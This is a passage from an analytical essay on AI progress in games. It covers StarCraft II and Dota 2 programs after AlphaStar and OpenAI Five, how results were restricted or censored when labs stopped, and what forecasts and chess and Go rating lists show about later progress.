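AlphaStar's improvement had not clearly levelled off either. It rose from the top 0.5% of players to the top 0.15% between day 27 and day 44 of training, and the midpoint version's rating was still climbing when DeepMind stopped testing it. More training might have produced a version that could beat champions under the 2019 limits. It might also have improved AlphaStar's play against its own League faster than its play against people.

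### Programs since AlphaStar

Silver told Rock Paper Shotgun that a university could probably match AlphaStar's results if it used its resources well. The League had trained twelve agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's TPU chips, for a total of almost 17,000 chip-days. In *TStarBot-X* (2020), Han, Xiong and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent found that a faithful copy of DeepMind's method failed when they ran it with far less computing power. They had to change the League, add hand-written rules to guide the search for strategies and use a smaller network. Their program could then compete with expert human players. They released its code and weights, which DeepMind had not done for AlphaStar.

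SCC (StarCraft Commander), from another Chinese company, inspir.ai, has the best claim to have beaten top professionals. *SCC* (2020) reports that the program defeated Grandmaster players in test matches and top professionals in a live event, after training with about a tenth as much computing as AlphaStar. At the event, in June 2020, it beat the Chinese professionals Li Peinan ("TIME") and Huang Huiming ("TooDming") 2–0 each. Four straight wins put the 95% lower bound on its chance of winning a game at 47%, which doesn't rule out that the players were slightly better. The result was stronger than any the 2019 version of AlphaStar officially recorded against professionals, but it didn't come from a long match against the world's best player.

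DI-star (2021), from the Chinese open-source group OpenDILab, is more useful for finding weaknesses. Its developers say it reached Grandmaster level, and they released a trained agent that people can download and practise against as often as they like, as Go players can with KataGo. The released agent covers only one of the game's match-ups, Zerg against Zerg.

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent tried to improve AlphaStar's League with a system called ROA-Star. They gave each exploiter a particular strategy to pursue, so that the exploiters would search more widely, and trained their agents to recognise what an opponent was doing and respond. Both changes address faults that players had seen in AlphaStar, especially its failure to adapt during a game. The researchers called ROA-Star superhuman and said it needed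 far less computing than AlphaStar. But it does not appear to have played a formal match against a world champion, so the public record does not support calling it superhuman.

DeepMind returned to StarCraft II in 2023, but not to public play. *AlphaStar Unplugged*, by Mathieu and colleagues, set up a benchmark for offline learning, in which programs learn only from recorded human games. Its best agents won 90% of games against AlphaStar's old imitation network, which had averaged 3,699 MMR. By Blizzard's formula, that win rate implies a lead of about 730 points, so the new agents would be rated around 4,400 if the lead held against human players. This was a real advance in offline learning, but the estimated rating is far below what AlphaStar had reached in 2019.

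Language models play at a much lower level still. In *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023), Ma and colleagues converted the game into text and had models choose the strategy while ordinary code carried it out. Their agents could beat the built-in AI at its "Harder" setting. That is weaker than the "Elite" setting, which DeepMind put at around the level of a human in the Gold league, four leagues below Grandmaster. In *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025), Ahn and colleagues extended this kind of test to all the match-ups between races, again with the built-in AI as an opponent. Neither of these tests included a match against a professional, and neither did the 2026 StarSkirmish test, in which models wrote programs for Brood War.

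## How much of Dota 2 did OpenAI Five master, and who followed?

OpenAI Five learned a reduced version of Dota 2 well enough to win twelve arranged games in a row against professional teams. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. OpenAI tried to add more but ran out of time before the new ones reached professional level. No later program appears to have played Dota 2 as well. Tencent built a program for a similar game with 40 heroes, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that OpenAI's approach could have handled a larger pool.

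### What OpenAI left out of the game

When OpenAI announced the program in June 2018, it hoped to play top professionals that August with a limited choice of heroes as the only restriction. Adding the missing parts of the game took longer. The table draws on OpenAI's July 2018 post setting out the rules for the Benchmark, its first big public match, and on the technical paper by Berner and colleagues.

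| | June 2018 | Benchmark, August 2018 | Match against OG, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero pool | 5, the same for both teams | 18 | 17 |
| Drafting (teams take turns choosing heroes) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wards, which reveal part of the map | No | Yes | Yes |
| Roshan, a powerful neutral monster | No | Yes | Yes |
| Invisibility | No | Yes | Yes |
| Couriers, which carry items to heroes | Five per team, impossible to kill | Five per team, impossible to kill | One per team, possible to kill |
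| Items | No Divine Rapier, Bottle or several others | No Divine Rapier or Bottle | Both allowed |
| Items that let a player control several units | No | No | No |
| Reaction time | 80 milliseconds | 200 milliseconds | 217 milliseconds on average |
| Interface | Game data instead of a picture | Game data instead of a picture | Game data instead of a picture |

Having five couriers that nobody could kill greatly changed how OpenAI Five played. In a normal game, a badly hurt hero has to stop attacking and go somewhere to heal. The couriers brought OpenAI Five a constant supply of healing items, so its heroes could keep pushing towards the enemy base. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) acknowledges that many viewers felt this was not real Dota. OpenAI switched to a single courier less than a week before the program played at that tournament.

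Berner and colleagues listed only two limits remaining by the time of the OG match, the 17 heroes and the ban on items that let a player control several units. But hand-written rules also chose which items the program bought, which abilities it improved first and which items it kept ready for use, and they controlled its courier. OpenAI had planned to remove the last of these rules after its losses at The International, but kept them because the program was winning without the change. Berner and colleagues thought it could have become stronger by learning these decisions itself.

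The interface gave the program some advantages too. At every step, it received about 16,000 values describing the game, including details that a person has to click through menus or move the view to find. Each of the five heroes was controlled by a copy of the same network. The copies received almost the same information and shared part of what they computed from it, while human teammates have to talk to share what they know. Berner and colleagues did not believe the interface biased the comparison with people much, but they reported no matches with a stricter interface.

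Reflexes probably mattered less for OpenAI Five than they did for AlphaStar in December 2018. When OpenAI increased the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, it saw no change in how the program played. That was still somewhat faster than people, who take about 250 milliseconds to react to a visual cue in a laboratory and probably longer during a Dota game. OpenAI attributed the program's strength mainly to teamwork.

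### The matches of 2018 and 2019

Berner and colleagues list every major match that OpenAI Five played against highly skilled people. Several took place in private.

| Date | Opponent | Games won–lost | How the teams got their heroes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Five strong players, four of them with professional experience | 2–1 | Draft in two games; the audience chose the program's heroes in the third |
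| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret (private) | 1–2 | Draft |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 | A third party chose |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium (private) | 3–0 | Preset in two games, draft in one |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports (private) | 4–0 | Preset in one, draft in one, same heroes for both teams in two |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance (private) | 3–0 | Draft, with a "reverse" draft in the last game |
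| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | Draft |

The Benchmark showed how much the choice of heroes could matter. OpenAI Five's network estimated its chance of winning throughout a game, and OpenAI used its estimate at the start of a game to judge each of the 11 million possible pairings of two teams. After the first draft, the estimate was 95%, although human observers thought the teams were about even. After the second, it was 76%. OpenAI Five won both games. Before the third game, the audience deliberately gave the program a bad team. The estimate fell to 2.9%, and the program lost.

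Part of OpenAI Five's advantage came from drafting. It had a rating for every pairing of teams that could be drawn from a small pool of heroes, while its opponents were used to choosing from all the heroes in the game. In the first game against OG, the program's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick. The network learned these estimates from games against itself, so they show which team of heroes was better when OpenAI Five played both sides. OG might have played its heroes better than the program would have.

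The five early losses all came in August 2018 and lasted more than 35 minutes, while none of the program's wins up to then had lasted more than 32. According to Berner and colleagues, early versions tended to take big team fights rather than collect resources for later. This won games quickly if the fights went well, but the program had no way to recover if it fell behind. At The International it had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games, but lost both.

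Longer training seems to have reduced the problem. Two of the wins over Team Lithium that October took more than 48 minutes, so the program could win long games by then. It also learned to avoid fights and gather resources when behind. The OG match gave little further evidence. In a forum thread about the match, the writer gwern wondered whether the program had really improved at long-term strategy or had just become so strong early in games that OG never got to test it.

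### What the win over OG proved

Two straight wins don't rule out that OG was the better team, by the bound calculated earlier (22%). OG was also not the best team in the world at the time. It had won The International eight months earlier, but Alex Irpan noted in a blog post about the match that one ranking of professional teams now placed it 11th.

The longer record is much more convincing. OpenAI Five won all twelve games against the last four teams in the table, which puts the lower bound on its win rate at 78%, or a lead of about 220 Elo points. Drafting can't explain the whole streak, because the program didn't choose its own heroes in at least five of the games. The streak covers several versions of the program and teams of different strength, so 78% is a rough lower bound on its average win rate, not on its win rate against OG.

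However, all of these teams were playing an unfamiliar game. A commenter in gwern's forum thread argued that professionals had no reason to practise with 17 heroes, since no tournament used those rules and practice is hard work. He also thought OG wasn't taking the match seriously. OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, said afterwards that his team would certainly win at least one of five more games and would win "very very reliably" if it could play fifty. Irpan reports that Sundstein had noticed flaws in how the program handled vision, meaning what each team can see of the map.

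N0tail may have been too confident, but nobody tested his claim. The twelve wins are good evidence that OpenAI Five was better than professional teams at the 17-hero game when those teams had played it only a few times. They are much weaker evidence about teams that had practised.

### Arena

A few days later, from 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five. According to Berner and colleagues, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. The program won 7,215 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%.

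In 3,140 of those wins, the human team left before the end, sometimes straight after a bad draft. Without these games, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Most of the teams that left were probably losing, so counting only finished games slightly understates the program's record, though the full count includes a few teams that left for technical or personal reasons. The two figures differ too little to matter much.

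The strength of the opponents matters more. About 15,000 people took part in the competitive mode, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, and few of them can have been professionals. The people who beat the program were much better than average. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that there were 115 of them, with an average matchmaking rating of 6,500, when 5,000 was enough for the top 5%. The first human win came after 459 games. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that it went to Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand.

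The 42 human wins were unevenly spread. One team won ten games in a row. Berner and colleagues count 29 teams that beat the program at least once, so the other 28 shared 32 wins, and at least 24 of them won exactly once. Press reports differ on the shorter streaks. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) mentions three other teams with three straight wins each, which would require two more wins than these totals allow.

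The team with ten wins had evidently found something that worked, since luck alone can't explain its streak. A team with a 1% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row about once in 10^20 attempts. Even allowing for this being the best streak among 3,193 teams, the 95% lower bound on this team's chance of winning a game is about a third.

ONE Esports reports that the team kept split-pushing. In this strategy, players spread out and attack undefended buildings, avoiding the big fights in which OpenAI Five was strongest. OpenAI had turned off learning for the event, so a team that found a good plan could use it again in the next game. A human team that lost this way several times would have changed how it defended.

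OpenAI's Greg Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of "easy-to-execute exploits" that work on ordinary game bots. The evidence supports him. People found many simple tricks against OpenAI's earlier one-on-one bot at The International in 2017, but in Arena even the teams that had beaten OpenAI Five won only 24% of their games. That rate is biased upward, because it counts only teams with at least one win. Split-pushing is also a normal Dota strategy that takes skill, unlike the ring trap in Go.

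But players could easily have missed a stranger weakness in OpenAI Five during four days of public play, just as people playing KataGo missed one for three years. Nobody outside OpenAI could train an adversary against OpenAI Five without access to it.

The restrictions may also have protected the program from split-pushing, the strategy that did work. A commenter in gwern's thread pointed out that the 17 available heroes didn't include Dota's best split-pushers, which can move quickly around the map. Teams could have picked those heroes in the full game, but the program would also have trained against them and might have learned to defend against them.

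### The experiments with more heroes

OpenAI found that training with 18 heroes was hardly slower than with 5, and expected the same of larger pools. After The International, it spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. With the new heroes, the program reached a matchmaking rating of about 5,000, as good as the top 5% of players but well short of professionals. It was still improving, but not fast enough to be ready for the match against OG, so OpenAI went back to the old pool. It also dropped the hero Lich because an update to Dota had changed his abilities.

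OpenAI had several ideas about what had gone wrong. The network might have been too small for so many heroes, or the system that chose opponents during training might have needed changes. The program might also have needed more time to learn the new heroes, since it had to do so while playing against heroes it had already practised for months.

Berner and colleagues later tried pools of up to 80 heroes in a smaller experiment. With 80, early training ran at about 0.8 times the speed it did with 17. They suggested that a program could therefore reach a similar level with all 80 for about 20% more training time. (A speed of 0.8 strictly means 25% more, since 1/0.8 is 1.25.)

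This experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds. To compare the pools fairly, OpenAI tested every version with the same five heroes, so it measured how much the extra heroes slowed learning of those five, not how well the program played the other 75. It also covered only the beginning of training. In a similar set of small experiments, the highest level OpenAI used for comparison was 175 on its TrueSkill scale, on which a simple scripted bot scores about 105 and the version that beat OG scores 254. The trouble with 25 heroes had appeared much later, when the program needed to reach professional level. Berner and colleagues warned that the slowdown could get worse later in training.

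### Rerun and the cost of training

OpenAI Five had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute when it beat OG, compared with 35 at the Benchmark eight months earlier. These figures cover only the processors that adjusted the network, which made up about 30% of the cost. Most of the rest was spent on playing the training games.

Some of this effort went into keeping up with changes to the game and to the program. Each time Valve, Dota's publisher, released an update or OpenAI added an item, the existing network no longer quite fitted. Training a new one from scratch each time would have been too expensive, so OpenAI developed a method it called surgery, which meant enlarging or modifying the network while preserving how it already played, then continuing to train it. For example, a new input with a starting weight of zero has no effect until training changes that weight. OpenAI used surgery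 more than twenty times in ten months.

Rerun, which OpenAI started training in May 2019, used the final versions of the game and the network from the start. It trained for two months, used 150 petaflop/s-days of computing, about a fifth as much as OpenAI Five, and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues concluded that repeated alterations, which they called surgery, had left the original program stuck at a lower level than one trained from scratch could reach.

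A 98% win rate corresponds to an Elo lead of about 680 points. That lead may be inflated in the same way as the Go ratings, because it comes from games between two closely related programs, and Berner and colleagues report no games between Rerun and people. Still, the win rate is strong evidence that the program that beat OG was well below the best OpenAI's method could produce, even with only 17 heroes. OpenAI stopped Rerun because it only wanted to check that its final code could reproduce the earlier result.

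The comparison makes Rerun look slightly more efficient than it was. OpenAI chose Rerun's settings using what it had learned from ten months of training the first program, and Rerun could not have existed without that work. Anyone trying to repeat the result after the paper came out would have had the same advantage.

### Did the full game need only more computing?

There is a good case that OpenAI's method would have coped with all of Dota 2's heroes. Scaling up had solved the project's earlier problems, and larger hero pools had barely slowed early training. In gwern's thread, one member thought the method clearly could not handle every hero because the number of combinations would grow too large. Gwern replied that people could have said the same about five-against-five play after the one-on-one games of 2017, when it looked just as far out of reach.

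Rerun strengthens this case because it suggests the test would have taken relatively little compute. If 80 heroes really needed only 20–25% more training than 17, a program like Rerun could have learned them with under 200 petaflop/s-days, about a quarter of what OpenAI had already used to train OpenAI Five.

But OpenAI never ran that test, and some of the obstacles had nothing to do with computing power. Many of Dota's heroes rely on summoned creatures or copies of themselves, and OpenAI had left out control of several units at once to avoid the technical work. Drafting would also have needed a new method, because 117 heroes allow too many pairings of teams to look up.

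Even small additions to the game could disrupt training. When OpenAI trained Rerun with all the items available from the start, the item Divine Rapier made the program worse. A hero who dies drops this item, and either team can pick it up. Berner and colleagues suspected that this made the rewards in training too unpredictable to learn from. The item had not caused this problem for the first program, probably because OpenAI added it late, after changing how the heroes shared rewards. Without the item, Rerun kept improving. More computing alone would not have fixed the problem, and some of the hundred missing heroes might have caused similar trouble.

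OpenAI would probably have reached professional level with many more heroes if it had continued, because its method was still improving and it had several untried ideas for the 25-hero problem. No one knows whether it could have done so with all 117. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at a restricted form of Dota 2, but it was not tested on the full game.

### Who took up Dota 2 afterwards?

Nobody is publicly known to have built a stronger Dota 2 program since 2019. A university or hobby group may have tried without much notice, but reaching OpenAI Five's level would have been expensive. Even Rerun used 1,024 graphics processors and about 51,000 processor cores for two months. Without OpenAI's trained network, a new team would also have had to start from scratch.

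Dota also keeps changing. OpenAI had to adapt its program to a new version of the game eight days before it played OG. Even if OpenAI had released the network, a later team would have had to retrain it for the current version or find opponents willing to play an old one. Go doesn't have this problem because its board and rules stay the same.

### Honor of Kings

The closest successor plays a different game. Honor of Kings, which Tencent publishes, is a game for mobile phones in which two teams of five heroes fight much as they do in Dota. Tencent's researchers started with one-on-one games. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a system with 600,000 processor cores and 1,064 graphics processors, which generated about 500 years of play per day for each hero. ("MOBA", for multiplayer online battle arena, is the name for this type of game.)

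Tencent then moved to teams of five and a pool of 40 heroes, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025). Forty heroes allow about 2 × 10^11 pairings of two teams, over 40,000 times as many as OpenAI Five's 17 heroes did. Tencent's program chose heroes with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out promising sequences of picks and estimates where they lead, instead of evaluating every pairing. OpenAI would have had to add a search like this, among other parts, to play the full game of Dota.

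Tencent reported that the program won 95.2% of 42 matches against professionals, which puts the 95% lower bound on its chance of winning at about 86%. Against highly ranked amateurs, it won 97.7% of 642,047 matches. These matches are a much better measurement than two games against OG, and a larger public test than Arena.

The Honor of Kings result with 40 heroes suggests that a bigger hero pool is not a fundamental obstacle to this kind of training. But Honor of Kings has different heroes, items and a different map from Dota 2, and people play it on a phone instead of with a mouse and keyboard, so a program trained for one game can't be tested on the other. Forty heroes are also only about a third of the 113 in the full game. Even a program that could play them all would not show why OpenAI Five progressed so slowly with 25, or whether it could have learned to control several units at once.

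### The League of Legends challenge

The next attempt at a game of this type may come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On 25 November 2025, Musk proposed that Grok 5, the company's next language model, play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. His conditions were unusually strict. According to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, Grok would have to watch the game through a camera pointed at a monitor and could not react or click faster than a person. Musk said Grok 5 was designed to learn any game by reading the instructions and experimenting.

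T1, the reigning world champions from South Korea, accepted. Sheep Esports reported that a co-founder of Riot Games, the publisher, had replied "Let's Discuss". That December, T1's star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said he expected the humans to win. According to NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話*, he later discussed the match on television with Lee Sedol, who warned that a program without limits on its reactions would be extremely dangerous for Faker. Faker agreed that the match would be pointless if the program could dodge everything instantly.

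The match does not appear to have taken place. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) said Grok 5 was expected in the first quarter of 2026, but in April International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* reported that there was still no confirmed date. A match under Musk's conditions would be a fairer test of a program's decisions than any of the 2018 and 2019 matches in Dota or StarCraft, because the program would have to read the game from a screen as people do. The number of games and the choice of heroes would matter just as much, but Musk's announced conditions covered neither.

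## What happens to a progress record when the leading lab leaves?

When a lab leaves a game, its headline result usually remains the last entry in the record. Later progress looks slower than it was, and programs can appear to have passed the best humans earlier than they did. Chess largely avoided these errors because volunteers kept rating programs after IBM retired Deep Blue in 1997. Go and StarCraft have no public record as complete as the one for chess.

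### Four distortions

When the leading lab leaves a game, the record of progress is censored, which means that observation stopped before anyone knew the true value. Similarly, if a patient is still alive when a medical trial ends, the doctors know only that the patient survived at least that long. Recording the last day of the trial as the date of death would make the treatment look worse than it was. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 points on DeepMind's own scale, so its method could reach at least that level, but on a graph with no later results, the score looks like the level at which progress stopped. Treating it as a plateau underestimates both the method's ceiling and the progress made after DeepMind left.

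Treating a restricted win as mastery makes programs appear to pass the best humans earlier than they did. OpenAI Five beat OG in 2019 in a version of Dota 2 limited to 17 heroes. If a dataset lists Dota 2 as mastered that year, but a program playing with all 117 heroes would not have beaten the best humans until 2021, the date is two years too early. Nobody has built such a program, so the size of the error is unknown. The error also makes the time programs spent in the human range look too short, because the date they entered it stays the same.

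During a burst of spending, a game's rate of progress reflects how much attention it gets as well as how difficult it is. Go had such a burst just before AlphaGo's first match. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, the programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops. Eleven months later, AlphaGo played Fan Hui with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors. The site lists corporate sponsorship and neural networks among the reasons Go programs improved. Go programmers had started to consider neural networks late in 2014.

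A burst of spending by a leading lab can fit several years of ordinary progress into one. Someone who ignores the extra spending will underestimate the game's difficulty while the lab is working on it and overestimate it after the lab leaves. Spending doesn't explain everything, though. AlphaGo Zero ran on only four TPUs and was much stronger than the 2015 version of AlphaGo.

Stopping on a win makes the winner look stronger than it is. Suppose two sides are evenly matched, and one of them keeps playing series until it wins one. Its chance of losing the first three is (1/2)^3, or 1/8, so it has a 7/8 chance of ending on a win within three series. Even a weaker side, with a 30% chance of winning each series, would do so 66% of the time. The final win is therefore weak evidence of which side is better. Counting every series removes most of the bias. If the evenly matched side stops after three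 series at the latest, it plays 1.75 series on average and wins 0.875 of them, exactly half.

This example only partly resembles a lab that improves its program between matches. The side in the example is equally strong in every series, so it wins the last one by luck. A lab may win its last match because its program got better, in which case counting the losses of earlier, weaker versions would make the final version look worse than it was.

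Deep Blue's two matches against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, illustrate both problems. Deep Blue lost the first match 4–2 in 1996. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the team then improved how it evaluated positions and endgames, hired more grandmasters as advisers, and won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. Kasparov demanded another match, but IBM retired the machine, according to *Kasparov defeats chess-playing computer*. Deep Blue scored 5.5 out of 12 over both matches, or 46%, which probably understates the 1997 version's strength. But the second match alone proves little, because only three of its games had a winner, and an equal player would win at least two of three half the time.

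Stopping on a win matters less for the later exits. AlphaGo never lost a public match. OpenAI Five lost at The International, but by the time it beat OG it had won ten games in a row against other professional teams. OpenAI had also announced before the OG match that it would be OpenAI Five's last.

A lab can avoid this bias by fixing the number of games in advance or by playing so many that a lucky streak hardly matters. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that played for two months on the public ladder of Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. The program came first in all ten weekly standings and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, or leads of about 180 and 100 Elo points.

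### AI Impacts' tables

In October 2020, AI Impacts published pages estimating how long programs took to cross the human range in several games. Two of these are *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020). The pages are useful because they put very different games into the same format.

| Game | Beginner to superhuman | Time above superhuman by 2020 | What the evidence supports |
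|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957–2006, about 49 years | 14 years | Rating lists cover the later progress |
| Go | Before 1987 to 2017, over 30 years | Over 3 years | Superhuman by 2017, with no later measurement on the same scale |
| StarCraft | 1998–2018, about 21 years | Over 2 years | High professional level in 2018, with advantages people lack |

The Go page contains a clear case of censoring. In her summary, Grace puts the time from superhuman level to "the current highest performance" at three years, from 2017 to 2020. But 2020 is the year she wrote the page, and the latest result she cites is AlphaGo Zero's win over Master in October 2017. The same method would have given zero years in that month and would give nine now. Her table has ">3", which is better because it shows that the period had not ended. Someone who reads only the summary could easily conclude that measurements showed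 Go programs improving until 2020.

Korzekwa's StarCraft table lists a win under restricted conditions as superhuman play. He wrote in his summary that programs took about 21 years to reach a "high professional human level", but in the table he labelled the same period "Beginner to superhuman". His text supports the summary. He wrote that AlphaStar's win over MaNa, who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship standings, did not imply that the program was generally the stronger player. He added that AlphaStar would compare less favourably if it could not give commands faster than a person. His analysis of those speeds a year earlier was one of the best reasons to doubt the result. His March 2021 version still has the "superhuman" row.

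The StarCraft dates also come from two different games. The 1998 start date is for StarCraft: Brood War bots and is based on private conversations with people who write them. The 2018 end date is for a StarCraft II match.

A corrected table would leave the end date for StarCraft blank. If no program has yet become superhuman under limits close to a person's, the crossing has taken more than 28 years so far. But that figure would be a misleading measure of how hard StarCraft is, because it includes the years since DeepMind stopped trying in 2019, and few others have had its resources.

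AI Impacts was stricter about chess than about StarCraft. It didn't count Deep Blue's win in 1997, because winning one match doesn't show that a program is stronger overall. It chose 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902, above the highest human rating on record, the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen later reached. Using 1997 would have shortened the time chess programs took to cross the range of human performance from 49 years to 40. By this standard, AlphaStar's five wins over MaNa would not have been enough to call it "superhuman".

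The chess page also has a smaller inconsistency. Its summary gives about 11 years from superhuman level to the best performance so far, while the text gives at least 14 years of further progress. Eleven years would fit an end date of 2017, when DeepMind presented AlphaZero, but the ratings on the page keep rising until 2020.

### Forecasts for StarCraft

In the 2016 survey published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers when a program playing from a video of the screen could beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time. The median forecasts gave a 10% chance within two years, 50% within five and 90% within ten. Ten years have now passed, and no program is publicly known to have done it.

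The experts' forecast is hard to score because the question asked when the task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. DeepMind might have been able to do it by 2021 with another year of work, in which case the experts' median was right, but nobody can check.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a second survey, run in 2019, that avoided this problem by asking when tasks would be "achieved and made public". Answers to that question are easier to score, but they depend on what labs choose to attempt and publish. The paper puts the 2016 survey's median forecast for StarCraft at about 2023, using a different way of combining the answers, and gives no new StarCraft forecast from 2019. It counts only two of the 2016 milestones as achieved by January 2022, one in poker and one in Atari games,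 so AlphaStar's Grandmaster result did not qualify.

A researcher at Rethink Priorities found it difficult to judge, even with hindsight, whether AI had achieved the StarCraft milestone. He scored the 2016 forecasts in February 2023, in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, and on 3 March changed his verdicts on StarCraft and one other milestone. His table now lists StarCraft as not achieved.

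The change made no difference to the experts' accuracy on StarCraft. The Brier score he used is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way:

(0.5 − 1)² = (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25

The experts' overall score still worsened from 0.19 to 0.21. The other revised milestone can explain this, because he now counted it as achieved and the experts had given it only a 10% chance of being achieved by then.

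The survey's question about Angry Birds, a mobile game in which players launch birds at structures, shows how much attention from labs can matter. Experts in both 2016 and 2019 expected programs to beat the best Angry Birds players before reaching any other milestone. The 2016 group gave this a 90% chance of happening within six years, but it had not happened by February 2023. In the comments on the same post, the Rethink Priorities researcher attributed the delay mostly to "no labs seriously trying it". If he is right, Angry Birds looks harder than StarCraft in the record only because DeepMind worked on StarCraft.

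AI Impacts ran the survey again from June to August 2022, as the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. New forecasts are a poor substitute for new matches, because experts don't always know what programs can already do. The Rethink Priorities researcher noted in the comments that he judged many milestones to have been met before that survey went out, yet the median expert still expected them to be some years away.

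Forecasting websites can handle censoring better, because they allow an answer such as "later than this date". On Metaculus, where the public makes and scores predictions, *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional* has the answer 24 January 2019, the day DeepMind announced AlphaStar's wins over TLO and MaNa. A question posted that November, *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050, 2019), set a harder test. It closed four years later with the answer "More than 30 Nov 2023".

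Both answers are reasonable, but StarCraft would appear finished in a dataset that used only the first. The second is a properly recorded censored value, though it does not show that programs tried and failed to beat a top-ten player, since hardly anyone arranged such a match.

### Chess after Deep Blue and AlphaZero

Chess programs improved greatly after Deep Blue retired in 1997, and public rating lists recorded gains that a record ending that year would have missed. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, the top rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, or about 47 points a year. Programs had gained about 43 points a year on average between 1957, when they were rated around 800, and 2006. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because the 1957 rating comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find, and the Swedish testers moved to faster hardware over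 time.

Chess then lost a leading lab for a second time. In December 2017, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, a lead of about 100 Elo points. DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, so it never appeared on the public rating lists. Stockfish did appear on them, and it kept improving. Its developers measured version 15 as 36 points stronger than version 14. Three gains of that size would cover AlphaZero's lead, and the project has since reached version 19. Today's Stockfish is therefore very probably stronger than the AlphaZero of 2017, although nobody can confirm this with a match.

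The best ratings on three public lists show the scale of the record.

| List | Date | Program | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish Chess Computer Association | 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 |
| Swedish Chess Computer Association | July 2020 | Best on the list | 3558 |
| CCRL, fast games | May 2026 | Stockfish 17.1 | 3792 |
| Stefan Pohl Computer Chess | November 2026 | Stockfish development version | 3914 |

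The lists use different scales, so the last two rows do not show a gain of 122 points in six months. Stefan Pohl Computer Chess, a list run by an enthusiast, fixes its scale by setting Stockfish 19 to 3905. In January, it had set Stockfish 17.1 to 3854. The 51-point difference is a rough indication of how much the engine improved, if the new value was calculated from the old scale.

A few people with ordinary computers can keep a record going for two decades, provided they can download the programs. By May, CCRL (2026), a group of volunteers, had recorded almost 2 million games by 2,782 chess programs on its list for fast games. Two testers ran the 808,907 games on a smaller list for Chess960, a form of chess with shuffled starting positions, in a project that dates back to 2005 (*The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)*, 2026). In September, Banks (2026) thanked six active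 testers and scheduled the first long games for Stockfish 19 in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*.

Lc0, an open-source successor modelled on AlphaZero, was also on the September rating list for Chess960. Its rating of 4080, with an uncertainty of 21 points, was only 21 points behind the leader's, so the two engines may be about equally strong.

Even the chess record doesn't show how far engines are ahead of people. Stefan Pohl Computer Chess calls its rating unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because it believes superhuman engines can't be rated realistically on the human scale. Engines play almost all their rated games against each other, which can inflate the rating gaps between them, as it did in Go. The rating lists are good evidence that engines kept improving and of which ones are best, but weaker evidence of their rating lead over Magnus Carlsen.

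### Is there a similar record for Go?

Go has partial records, but none that covers AlphaGo Zero and its successors on one scale. The graph on computer-go.info comes closest to a human scale. It uses games between leading programs and people of known strength. If the person loses, the program was probably not much weaker than that person, and if the person wins, the program was probably not much stronger. Such a record is hard to continue because each game gives only a lower or an upper bound, so it takes many games to narrow the range.

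Handicap games made it possible to rate Go programs against professionals long before the programs could challenge them on equal terms. At the end of 1997, three trainee professionals from Taiwan each gave the program Handtalk an 11-stone start, and two of them lost. computer-go.info adjusted for the handicap and placed Handtalk at around 6 kyu, an amateur rank. Once programs beat everyone on equal terms, only games in which they gave stones to professionals could add an upper bound on their strength. KataGo played such games in 2026, but the graph ends in 2017.

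Programs can also be rated against one another. KataGo's site has done this since 2020, but only for its own networks. Developers have also used the Computer Go Server (CGOS), which is closer to the chess lists because it rates programs from different teams through automated games. Neither includes AlphaGo Zero, so Go programmers can measure progress since DeepMind left but can't put it on the same scale as earlier progress.

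### Stratego

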